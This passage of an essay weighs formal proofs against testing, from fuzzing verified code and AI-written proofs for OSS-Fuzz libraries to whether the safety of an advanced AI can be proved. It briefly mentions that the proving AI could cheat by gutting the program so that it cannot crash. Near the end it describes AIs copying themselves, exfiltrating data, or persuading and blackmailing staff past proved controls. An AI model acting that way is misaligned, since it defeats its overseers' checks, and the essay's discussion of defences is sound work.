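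The other fault was in lean-zip's own code for unpacking archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The program doesn't check the size given in a file's header against the file's actual size, so a tiny archive with a header that gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and stop.

Fuzzing found no memory errors in the code that the proofs covered. This is impressive because the theorem about compressing and decompressing applies only to files that lean-zip itself has compressed, while the fuzzers sent it files that no correctly working compressor would produce. Lean's type system partly explains the result, since it rules out many of the memory errors common in C.

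The post compares this result with an older one about CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and investigated whenever the outputs differed. They found bugs in every compiler they tested. CompCert's were in its front end, which had no proof at the time. They found none in its verified optimisation passes in about six years of processor time. This is stronger evidence for proof than a clean test of a single program would be, because the same tool had found many optimisation bugs in ordinary compilers. The tests were therefore probably strong enough to find such bugs in CompCert if it had them.

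Programs that depend heavily on their surroundings have done worse. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They tested the systems, read their code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The proofs had relied on false assumptions, mostly about the places where proved code meets unproved code. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool aimed at those places, which could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers can therefore use a proof's assumptions to decide what to test first.

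*Keel* (2026) describes a small program that checks proofs inside an operating-system kernel, and proves that the program never accepts an invalid one. Keel was still fuzzed, or run on deliberately damaged inputs, alongside an existing checker called BCF. The test used about 64 million damaged proofs. The paper explains that fuzzing "cannot add to a proof, but it tests what the proof trusts", in this case that the C code behaves on a real machine as the paper's model of C predicts. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The comparison also exposed faults in BCF, including inputs that could halt the whole machine if its kernel was set to stop at any warning.

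### Bugs that tests missed and proofs found

A proof can also expose bugs that years of testing missed. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries and released some of the proofs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude found bugs during this work "that had eluded detection for years".

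All these libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software continuously. Each has at least one harness, a short program that takes bytes from the fuzzer and passes them to the library. A fuzzer runs the harness on one input after another. Anthropic and Theorem instead turned each harness into a theorem about all inputs below a certain size. If *H* is the harness together with its library, the theorem is roughly

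$$\forall x\;\bigl(|x| < 64\text{ MB} \;\Rightarrow\; H(x)\text{ ends normally}\bigr)$$

In the method that *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes, a compiler turns the harness and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor, and adds instructions that make the program crash if it misuses memory. Proving that the program never crashes therefore proves that it never misuses memory in the ways these instructions detect. Software generates the exact theorem from the compiled program, so nobody has to write a specification by hand. Claude then writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq, a proof assistant, checks it.

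If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. It could cheat by rewriting the program to do almost nothing, so that the program can't crash. To discourage this, the developers penalise repairs, give credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and audit every change.

The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to reach. The comparison with fuzzing is unusually fair because both methods used the same harnesses and looked for the same kinds of failure. The proof's advantage was that it covered every input up to the limit, while the fuzzers had only sampled them.

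Proof projects often find bugs before they produce a finished theorem. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. By November 2026, they had covered about 16% of CPython, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but about 55 are more serious because ordinary Python code can trigger them and make the interpreter crash or damage its memory. Andrews and Zhang, like Smith, attribute these discoveries to the precision that a proof demands. For instance, a proof must specify what happens when an object changes a dictionary while Python is searching the dictionary for that object. Python's manual barely covers such cases. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that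 proof work on the compression library liblzma also exposed a bug, an operation on empty input whose effect C leaves undefined.

These cases suggest that trying to prove code correct can itself uncover bugs, not just confirm that testing has found them all. They are also evidence against treating long use and heavy testing as a substitute for proof, since these libraries had plenty of both.

### What the harness leaves out

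EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists several limits of the theorems about the OSS-Fuzz libraries. The theorems concern a model of a RISC-V machine running Linux with a fixed amount of memory, programs that do only one thing at a time, and inputs under 64 MB. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

Lim and colleagues consider the choice of harness a more serious limit. A harness usually calls a few of a library's functions in a fixed order, because its author wanted an efficient way to feed in random bytes, not a specification. A proof about the harness covers every input, but only for that sequence of calls.

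They illustrate this with an invented library that reads data from a stream in pieces. Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40. The library returns the first 40 and moves its reading position forward. The program then asks for another 40. Only 24 are left, but the library checks the request against the stream's total length of 64 instead of what remains, so it returns 40 bytes, the last 16 of them from memory beyond the end of the stream. Reading twice is an ordinary use of such a library, but the harness reads only once and never triggers the bug. The theorem that the harness never crashes is therefore true even though the library contains the bug.

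For 29 real libraries with published proofs, Lim and colleagues measured the share of functions available to outside programs that appear in the harness. The share averaged 22.1% and was 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. Even a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order, so these percentages may overstate how much the proofs cover.

They propose replacing these harnesses with broader ones that treat the input as a list of instructions: open a stream, read 40 bytes, read 40 more, close it. The new harness skips any step that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash after such misuse would be the caller's fault. Their harnesses include 89.3% of the functions on average. Proving that such a harness never crashes would be harder, because the proof has to cover call sequences of any length. As with binary search,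 the proof would need a property that stays true after every step. In the example, the property is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream, and the faulty code violates it.

Lim and colleagues have not proved any of these theorems, and they offer the harnesses to others as a challenge. But the harnesses also work for ordinary fuzzing, and the team found new bugs when they used them to test the libraries. They don't report how many or how serious these were, and as fuzzing researchers they have a professional interest in the method. Still, the finding fits the rest of the evidence. Proof found more than fuzzing when both used the same harness, but testing became useful again once somebody changed what the tests checked.

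### Testing the specification and the model

Most of the tests so far ran the finished program. Developers can also test the specification itself, which matters because Intel's engineers traced more faults to wrong specifications than to unfinished proofs. Ji, in a thesis at the University of Waterloo, describes a tool called Fast that tests a specification by deliberately damaging the code. If a damaged version still meets the specification, the specification has a gap. For example, if someone altered the hospital robot to hand out the wrong drug, the program would still pass the proof about total doses. The maker would then know that the specification omits which drug a patient should get.

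Specifications often leave details open deliberately, so not every gap is a mistake. Fast therefore runs the project's existing tests on the altered code to judge whether a gap is intentional. The tool helped to confirm 13 blind spots in one open-source project that uses formal verification and 21 in another. This method depends on tests that encode expectations missing from the specification.

Other tests compare the model in a proof with the real program. Andrews and Zhang ran each of their Lean copies against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which examines whether language models can fix real software problems with machine-checked proofs, includes a similar check. It found no disagreement between models of real functions and the functions themselves on 187.9 million inputs. For most of the comparisons, the model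 could not run in the same language as the real code, so the check used a Python translation of the model. Those results are weaker because a translation could hide a difference or introduce one.

Amazon requires this kind of comparison before releasing Cedar, an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. Amazon's cloud services use Cedar to decide whether to allow users' requests. Cedar's developers maintain two versions of the software that makes these decisions. The production version, written in Rust, is for customers. The other is a model written in Lean, which is about a tenth of the size and easier to reason about.

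The developers prove theorems about the Lean model. One is that if any rule forbids a request, Cedar denies it, whatever the other rules allow. Suppose a company lets all its staff read a folder but forbids contractors from reading it. Someone who is both must not get in. The proof covers every combination of rules and requests. But customers run the Rust version, and a mistake there could let the contractor in even though the theorem is true.

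The developers therefore run about 100 million random tests every night, giving the same rules and requests to the Lean and Rust versions and comparing the answers. Each test takes about 5 microseconds in Lean and 7 in Rust, so a night's tests take only about twenty minutes of processor time. The developers don't release a new version of Cedar unless the model, proofs and tests are all up to date.

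Cedar does what Hibbard recommends, and it shows that requiring both kinds of evidence can take little extra work once a project has a model that runs. But the random tests miss any mistake that the two versions share, and they can't show whether a customer has written the right rules. For example, if the company forgets to forbid contractors, both versions will correctly let the contractor in.

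## Can the safety or ethics of an advanced AI be proved at all?

It is much harder to describe exactly what an advanced AI should do than what a compiler, compression library or permission checker should do. With present methods, people can prove some useful limits on such an AI, mostly on what it can do to other computers, but nobody can prove that it will treat people well.

Proving that an advanced AI is safe or ethical faces three separate obstacles. A theorem limits what one program can determine about another. People have no agreed formal definition of harm or ethical conduct. Nobody has an exact description of the world in which the AI acts. The theorem is the least serious of the three, although it sounds the most final.

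### No checker can judge every program

The theorem is due to the American logician Henry Rice. Number all possible programs, and write $\varphi_n$ for the function that program *n* computes. Let *P* be the set of programs with some property, such as never giving a harmful answer. Rice's theorem applies if some programs have the property and others lack it, and if the property depends only on what a program computes, so that

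$$\varphi_m = \varphi_n \;\Rightarrow\; (m \in P \Leftrightarrow n \in P)$$

Under these conditions, no program can take any *n* whatever and always report correctly whether *n* is in *P*.

Suppose a checker reads any program and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Someone could then write a program that first runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code. If the answer is "safe", the program gives harmful advice. If the answer is "unsafe", it prints "hello" and stops. Either answer is wrong, so a checker that always answers can't always be right. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem and conclude that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model does what its designers intended.

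It may be possible to prove that a particular AI is safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a research centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk, explains that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas developers want to know about a specific one. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "hello" whatever the input is plainly safe. Rice's theorem does rule out a universal checker that could pass or fail an AI built in any way one likes, so anyone who wants a proof has to design the system with the proof in mind.

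Melo and colleagues recommend this too, and their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), gives a simple design. A second program, the judge, checks each of the AI model's outputs. If the judge approves the output, the system releases it. If not, the system releases a fixed reply that the judge is known to approve. The system therefore releases only approved outputs, regardless of how the model works inside, provided that the model and the judge always finish running.

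The design leaves the whole difficulty of recognising a bad output to the judge. The judge also checks only one output at a time, so a judge that approves single doses of up to 4 g would have approved both doses in the hospital robot's midnight overdose. Melo and colleagues similarly point out that a guarantee about each run of a model does not automatically carry over to an AI agent, which runs the model repeatedly in a loop and may never stop.

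Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because they have limited memory. Somebody could in principle run a neural network on every possible input, but as with Dijkstra's multiplier, this would take far too long. The obstacle is therefore computing time, which clever design can sometimes reduce.

### Proofs that an agent obeys its rules

Design doesn't help if people can't say what they want to prove. A well-known puzzle in ethics is whether to divert a runaway trolley that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about many such cases, so there is no agreed list of right answers to write into a specification. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask what researchers can still prove about a machine that reasons about ethics.

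An early system by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, described in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, controls an unmanned aircraft and compares how ethical its possible plans are. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. A policy, which people write in advance, ranks the violations by seriousness. If the engine fails, for example, one plan might damage a farmer's crops and another might endanger drivers on a road. If the policy ranks danger to people as worse, the software should choose the plan that might damage the crops.

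The researchers then used model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a model of the system. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports their proof that the agent carries out a plan it knows to be unethical only when it has no ethical plan, and that it then chooses the least unethical one. This is an achievement because the planner may produce plans that nobody foresaw. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that vehicles will sometimes face complex ethical decisions as well as laws to obey.

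But the theorem covers only plans whose labels mark them as unethical. If the planner fails to notice the drivers, the agent may land on the road, and the theorem will still be true. It will also be true if somebody writes the ranking upside down and the agent puts crops before drivers. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) also reports that the researchers assumed the system's ordinary behaviour to be ethical and used the ranking only in exceptional circumstances.

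In a later project, a robot had to decide how to stop a person from walking into danger. The researchers used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a trial code of ethics, knowing that the laws have obvious faults. They checked every way the laws could rank two or three candidate actions. They proved, for instance, that the robot chose an action that broke the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only when every alternative broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher write that these proofs show that the robot follows the chosen preferences, but not that the preferences match the values of the people affected.

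A fault in the rules can be hard to see even when the rules are short. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that can switch on the lights and try to evacuate the residents. It follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers gave "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. Then they considered a fire at night, when the residents need the lights on to see their way out. The lights were then a bad effect used as the means to a good one, which the principle forbids, so the home did not evacuate anyone, although the two values add up to +9.

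The software had applied the principle exactly as the developers wrote it, but they had not expected the result and at first couldn't agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of having the lights on, which would remove it from the chain that leads to safety. The people who wrote the rules had missed the problem themselves, which is good evidence against some researchers' argument that a system is correct by construction once the people affected have read and approved its rules.

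Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend proving a second kind of property. Someone picks a scenario, decides what the machine should do in it, and checks that it does. They tried to verify, for example, that the smart home would always evacuate people from a fire, day or night. They acknowledge that this approach borrows from how people develop tests. A model checker can cover every variation of the scenario, but a person still has to think of the scenario and know the right response.

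More recent work gives researchers richer languages for stating rules. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a logic of obligation and time that Priya and Rao applied to loan decisions and to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Ghosh and Smith classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and check its behaviour as its surroundings change. Researchers can express more rules in these languages, but they can't use the languages to show which rules are right.

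Broad rules have their own problems. Hibbard considers the rule "Do not kill any humans or allow them to be killed." If a hitman is about to shoot somebody and only killing the hitman would prevent it, no action satisfies the rule. Changing it to "minimise the number of humans you kill or allow to be killed" solves that problem, but real machines can only approximate a minimum, which makes a proof much harder.

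Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour proof, acknowledge the problem with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who gets it. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Or they could limit something easier to measure that usually goes along with harm. A capable system could then keep that measure low while still doing harm, much as a school judged on exam results may teach only the exam. A test doesn't need a definition of harm. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes one in which a system passes if its choices are similar enough to those of an ethicist.

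### An ideal agent that never rewrites its goals

Even if people agreed on a specification, the proof would still depend on a description of the world. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) calls this perhaps the most important difference between verifying AI and verifying ordinary software. The correctness of ordinary software is judged against a known model of a machine, but designers know only part of the environment in which an AI will act.

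Hibbard's book contains a small example of what gets lost on the way from an ideal agent to a real one. Many people worry that an AI able to rewrite itself might drop the goals it started with. Proposition 8.1 shows that an ideal agent wouldn't. The agent keeps a history *h* of its actions and observations, and a utility function *u*(*h*) measures how good that history is by the agent's goals. A policy π takes the history and returns two things, the next action *a*′ and the policy π′ to follow afterwards, so the agent is free to replace its own policy at every step. The value of a policy is

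$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi',ha'), \qquad \text{where } \langle a',\pi'\rangle = \pi(h)$$

$$v(\pi,ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\; v(\pi,hao)$$

Here γ makes later utility count for less, and ρ(*o* | *ha*) is the probability of observing *o* after taking action *a*. A policy's value is the utility of the history so far plus the discounted value the agent expects from its next choice. The ideal agent π\* always picks the action and policy with the highest value, and changes policy only for a definite improvement.

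Hibbard proves by contradiction that π\* never changes. Suppose that after some history the agent could do better by taking action *a*′ and switching to a different policy π′. Then π′ must be worth more than π\* after at least one possible observation. The history up to that point and its utility are the same for both, so the difference must come from what each policy chooses next. But π\* by definition makes the most valuable choice available, so π′ can't choose anything better.

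The proof works for any utility function, so it would apply equally to Hibbard's chess machine, which would never give up its goal of playing chess, whatever that meant for people. The theorem is therefore about the stability of a machine's goals, which is good only if the goals themselves are good.

The theorem does not hold for the more realistic agent that Hibbard recommends building, because that agent breaks all four assumptions of the proof.

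| The proof assumes that the agent | Hibbard's realistic agent | What Hibbard suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | Can only approximate this, because its computing power and experience are limited | Estimate the errors, and don't let the agent act until they fall below a set threshold |
| Values an action by working out what its own policy would do afterwards | Learns the value of actions from a model of itself, so that it can judge whether more computing power would help | Rely on the practical success of learned models, such as DeepMind's program for playing Atari games |
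| Meets the world only through its observations and actions | Runs on hardware that other people or machines can alter | Spend heavily on defending it |
| Never acts at random | Sometimes acts at random so that rivals can't predict it | Allow this only when it gives the highest expected value |

These are good engineering suggestions, but they do not restore the theorem. Hibbard also could not remove the two features that cause the trouble, limited computing power and random action, because an agent with unlimited computing power can't exist and an agent that never acts at random is easy to exploit. For example, in a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a predictable player can lose every round.

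Hibbard gives three reasons why any agent's model of its environment will be approximate. The agent observes only part of the environment, has limited computing power for drawing conclusions, and has to start from arbitrary assumptions about which environments are likely. In theory, enough observations would lead it to the true model, but in practice it could not make enough of them. The universe has far more possible states than there are moments in a trillion years, even counting the shortest moments in physics.

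He adds that the laws of physics are not settled. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the same objection. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his suggestion that a proof of safety might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This seems to be the weakest of the reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that present theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. The lack of knowledge about particular things is a more serious problem. They acknowledge that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on the state of human cells.

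This is why Hibbard prefers estimating and reducing risk to seeking certainty. Even the most developed programme for proving AI safe starts from nearly the same position.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs will affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a proved upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

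The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be weak or strong. At the weak end, the world model is a simulator nobody can interpret, the specification is whatever a panel of people thinks, and the verifier is a handful of tests. At the strong end, somebody has checked the world model against the laws of physics, the specification covers everything people might want, and the proof is short enough to read. Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect the strongest version of every part. For example, they think a car's engineers could have a very exact model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

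People are the hardest thing to model. The proposed solution is for the world model to list everything that a pedestrian might do, without predicting which they will do, and for the verifier to show that the car is safe in each case. The guarantee is false if the list is too short, but if the list includes everything that is physically possible, the verifier may be unable to show that any moving car is safe.

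The framework also has a place for doubt about the world model itself. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then an AI that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world for *n* steps with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is one in ten thousand and the AI takes one step a second, the guarantee falls to about 37% after 10,000 steps, or less than three hours. To keep it at 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. The real risk may be much lower, because a mistake in the model needn't lead to harm. But ε has to come from comparing the model with the world, not from a proof, so this approach still needs observation and testing.

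Even so, there are strong arguments for seeking proofs. Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), write that it would be "perhaps even reckless" to rely entirely on tests when deploying an AI powerful enough to escape human control. They want developers to combine tests with formal methods. Dalrymple and colleagues emphasise that advanced AI will have adversaries, human and artificial, who search for the rare input that testers missed.

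Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably safe systems*. They mainly argue that people can easily check a proof even if they don't trust whoever wrote it. One proof checker for mathematics has only about 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program together with a proof, and people could safely run the program once the checker accepted the proof. They propose computer chips that run only code that has such a proof.

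Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the programs that run on these chips to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover useful methods, and other software would turn those methods into ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy example. A neural network learned to add numbers, an automated tool extracted its method as a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the training data. Addition is far simpler than what an advanced AI can do, and Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only a human-level AI could translate all its knowledge into code, by which point it may be too late.

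Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to safety. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that if a statement has no proof from a set of assumptions, there is some situation in which the assumptions are true and the statement is false. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is right for a finite computer that somebody has described completely. But a system may be safe even if nobody has found a proof yet. And when the assumptions describe people and laboratories, the situation in which safety fails may be one that the description allows but that can't occur in the real world.

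### What the guarantee would have to cover

No machine in use today comes with the kind of proof these programmes seek about its effects on the world. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a computer that helped guide the landing. The check covered every permitted input. But nobody had proved that the rover would land safely, or even that none of the computer's transistors would fail.

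DNA synthesisers, which build genetic material to order, show what can and can't be proved. Tegmark and Omohundro use them as an example, as do Dalrymple and colleagues. One possible specification is that the machine must never build any sequence on a list of known pathogens. This concerns the machine's inputs and outputs, so a proof is realistic. Another is that it must never build anything harmful. To support a proof of that, the world model would have to predict what an unknown virus does to a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in one deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and an infection can last for years.

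An AI agent can also cause harm through other people's machines. For example, a series of ordinary requests to a company's database might trigger an unknown fault that wipes it. A proof that the agent's own code is correct would not rule this out. The proof would also need to cover every system the agent might ever contact, including faults that nobody has discovered. Proving that a program does its job is therefore much easier than proving that it never causes damage elsewhere.

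A customer who receives a proof also has to know that it describes the machine they are using. Somebody may have changed the wiring or left a secret way in, and a customer using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper-proof hardware for this reason, but someone would still have to check that the proof about the hardware matches the actual hardware, so inspectors would have to keep visiting.

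Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans against humanity would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, while a proof of safety needs a model good enough to rule out all of them. The AI's model may also be impossible for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. That is a good reason to build world models, but it supports calling the results estimates rather than proofs. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and wants people to try it among other methods, but thinks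 that many papers substantially exaggerate what it can do.

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI don't ask for a proof that it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its website, they answer no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* and add that such a proof is "probably not possible even in principle", although MIRI used to insist on proof. They give the example of an attack called rowhammer. A circuit diagram may show that a program can't change a certain memory cell, but the program can disturb the cell electrically, and so change it, by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that society should take justified risks. They oppose building superintelligent AI because they think it would very probably kill everyone, not because it lacks a safety proof.

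### Fences around the model

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the really hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. AI has since made both far easier, as the proofs about open-source libraries show. Specifications and world models have improved much less. ARIA funds a research programme, Safeguarded AI, along the lines Dalrymple proposed, but nobody has yet produced a mathematical guarantee for the general behaviour of a leading AI model.

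Proofs about neural networks themselves remain modest. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the largest networks with proved properties are orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models. The property is usually local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For a network *f*, an input *x* and a small distance δ, the statement is

$$\forall x'\;\bigl(\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)\bigr)$$

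If *x* is a photograph of a stop sign that the network recognises, this guarantees that the network will also recognise every slightly altered version of that photograph, but it doesn't cover different photographs or what a car should do at the sign. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* said in 2017 that fully formal verification was probably unrealistic for complex systems as a whole, and especially hard for those that learn new ethical principles as they go.

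These limits support Hibbard's doubt that anyone can prove the ethical properties of an advanced AI. They are less of a problem for narrower claims about security, and much of the practical interest has moved there. Developers can prove things about the ordinary software that stands between the model and everything else, rather than about the model itself. This software is the judge from Melo and colleagues' design, but it only has to check whether the agent has permission for an action, not whether the action is ethical. Amazon's Cedar already makes this kind of check with proved rules.

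*AI Security Priorities*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among the measures it considers. The aim is to make specific dangerous actions provably impossible, such as an AI copying itself or secret data out of a company's computers. The paper discloses that one contributor could profit from the recommendation, having co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents. But the idea also has independent support from Dalrymple and colleagues, who list several similar projects that need no theory of human values, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time.

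A fence of this kind could greatly reduce the damage that a badly behaved AI can do, even if nobody understands the AI. But it blocks only the routes that its designers thought of, and a useful AI needs some routes to stay open. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they prefer proved hardware to human guards for the most dangerous machines. If an AI agent handles a company's email, a proof might establish that it can never open the payroll database itself, but the agent could still persuade an employee to open it.

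## How much confidence can tests give, alone or added to a proof?

A developer can run a system many times and count the failures, whether or not they have proved anything about it. If the system never fails in these tests, the number of tests sets a limit on how often it is likely to fail.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, and a tester tries *n* uses picked at random from those the system will meet in practice. If the result of one test has no bearing on the next, the chance that every test passes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a clean run, the tester can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a run very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means less than 5%, so the largest value that survives satisfies

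$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000 uses. A system that failed that often would pass all 3,000 tests only about one time in twenty.

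### A billion hours in the air

A bound of 0.1% is good enough for many products, but not for an aircraft. The usual requirement for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, to support the claim.

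Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. For a slightly different requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, they calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure. The wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

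They also checked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Later bugs take so long to find because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was about 22 times the expected wait for the next failure, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can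 give confidence that it hasn't.

Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in terms of betting odds. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the observer should give even odds that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures, but only about one chance in a thousand that the next million will be. To justify much more confidence, the observer needs a good reason to trust the system before the tests begin, which a proof could provide.

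### Adding tests to a proof

Bayes' rule shows how far tests can strengthen the confidence that a proof provides. Suppose that, once the proof is finished, its makers see a 90% chance that its assumptions hold and the system is free of some dangerous fault. That leaves a chance *d* of 10% that the fault is there. If it is, the system fails on a fraction *q* of its uses. After *n* clean tests, the chance of the fault is

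$$P(\text{fault}\mid n\text{ clean tests}) = \frac{d\,(1-q)^n}{d\,(1-q)^n + (1-d)}$$

If *q* is one in 1,000 and the system passes all 3,000 tests, (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> is about 0.05, and the chance of the fault falls from 10% to about 0.55%. If *q* is one in a million, a faulty system would pass all 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time, so passing them is hardly evidence that the fault is absent.

| Failure rate if the fault is there | Chance of the fault after 3,000 clean tests | After 3 million clean tests |
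|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.55% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.6% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.7% | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 9.97% | 0.55% |
| 1 in a billion | 10% | 9.97% |

In practice, nobody knows *q* in advance. Littlewood and Strigini note that if a proof turns out to be wrong, the system's true failure rate may be very high or very low. Suppose the makers split their 10% of doubt equally between a fault that shows once in 1,000 uses and one that shows once in a million. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance that the system has either fault is about 5.5%, and the rare fault accounts for about 95% of that. The tests have removed most of the doubt about the common fault but almost none about the rare one.

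This matters more as people use the system more. Over a billion uses, the rare fault would cause about 1,000 failures. That may be tolerable if a failure means a garbled reply, but not if it means a catastrophe, which is the case that worries Hibbard. A proof can help because it covers rare inputs as well as common ones. If the makers would have put the chance of the rare fault at 50% without the proof and put it at 10% with it, the proof has lowered their estimate by more than 3,000 tests could. The tests are still worth running, because they would quickly reveal whether the proof's assumptions fail often. A single genuine failure would show that the system has the fault, since a system without it can't produce one.

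The calculation also assumes that whoever or whatever marks the tests can recognise a failure. The script that added up the hospital robot's doses by calendar date would have missed every overdose split across midnight. With that script marking the tests, a faulty robot would be as certain to pass as a sound one, so the 10% would not change however many tests the robot passed.

The 90% is the least well-supported number in the example. Littlewood and Strigini complained in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Until somebody does, people who put a probability on a proof are relying mainly on their own judgement.

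### Two ways to shut down a reactor

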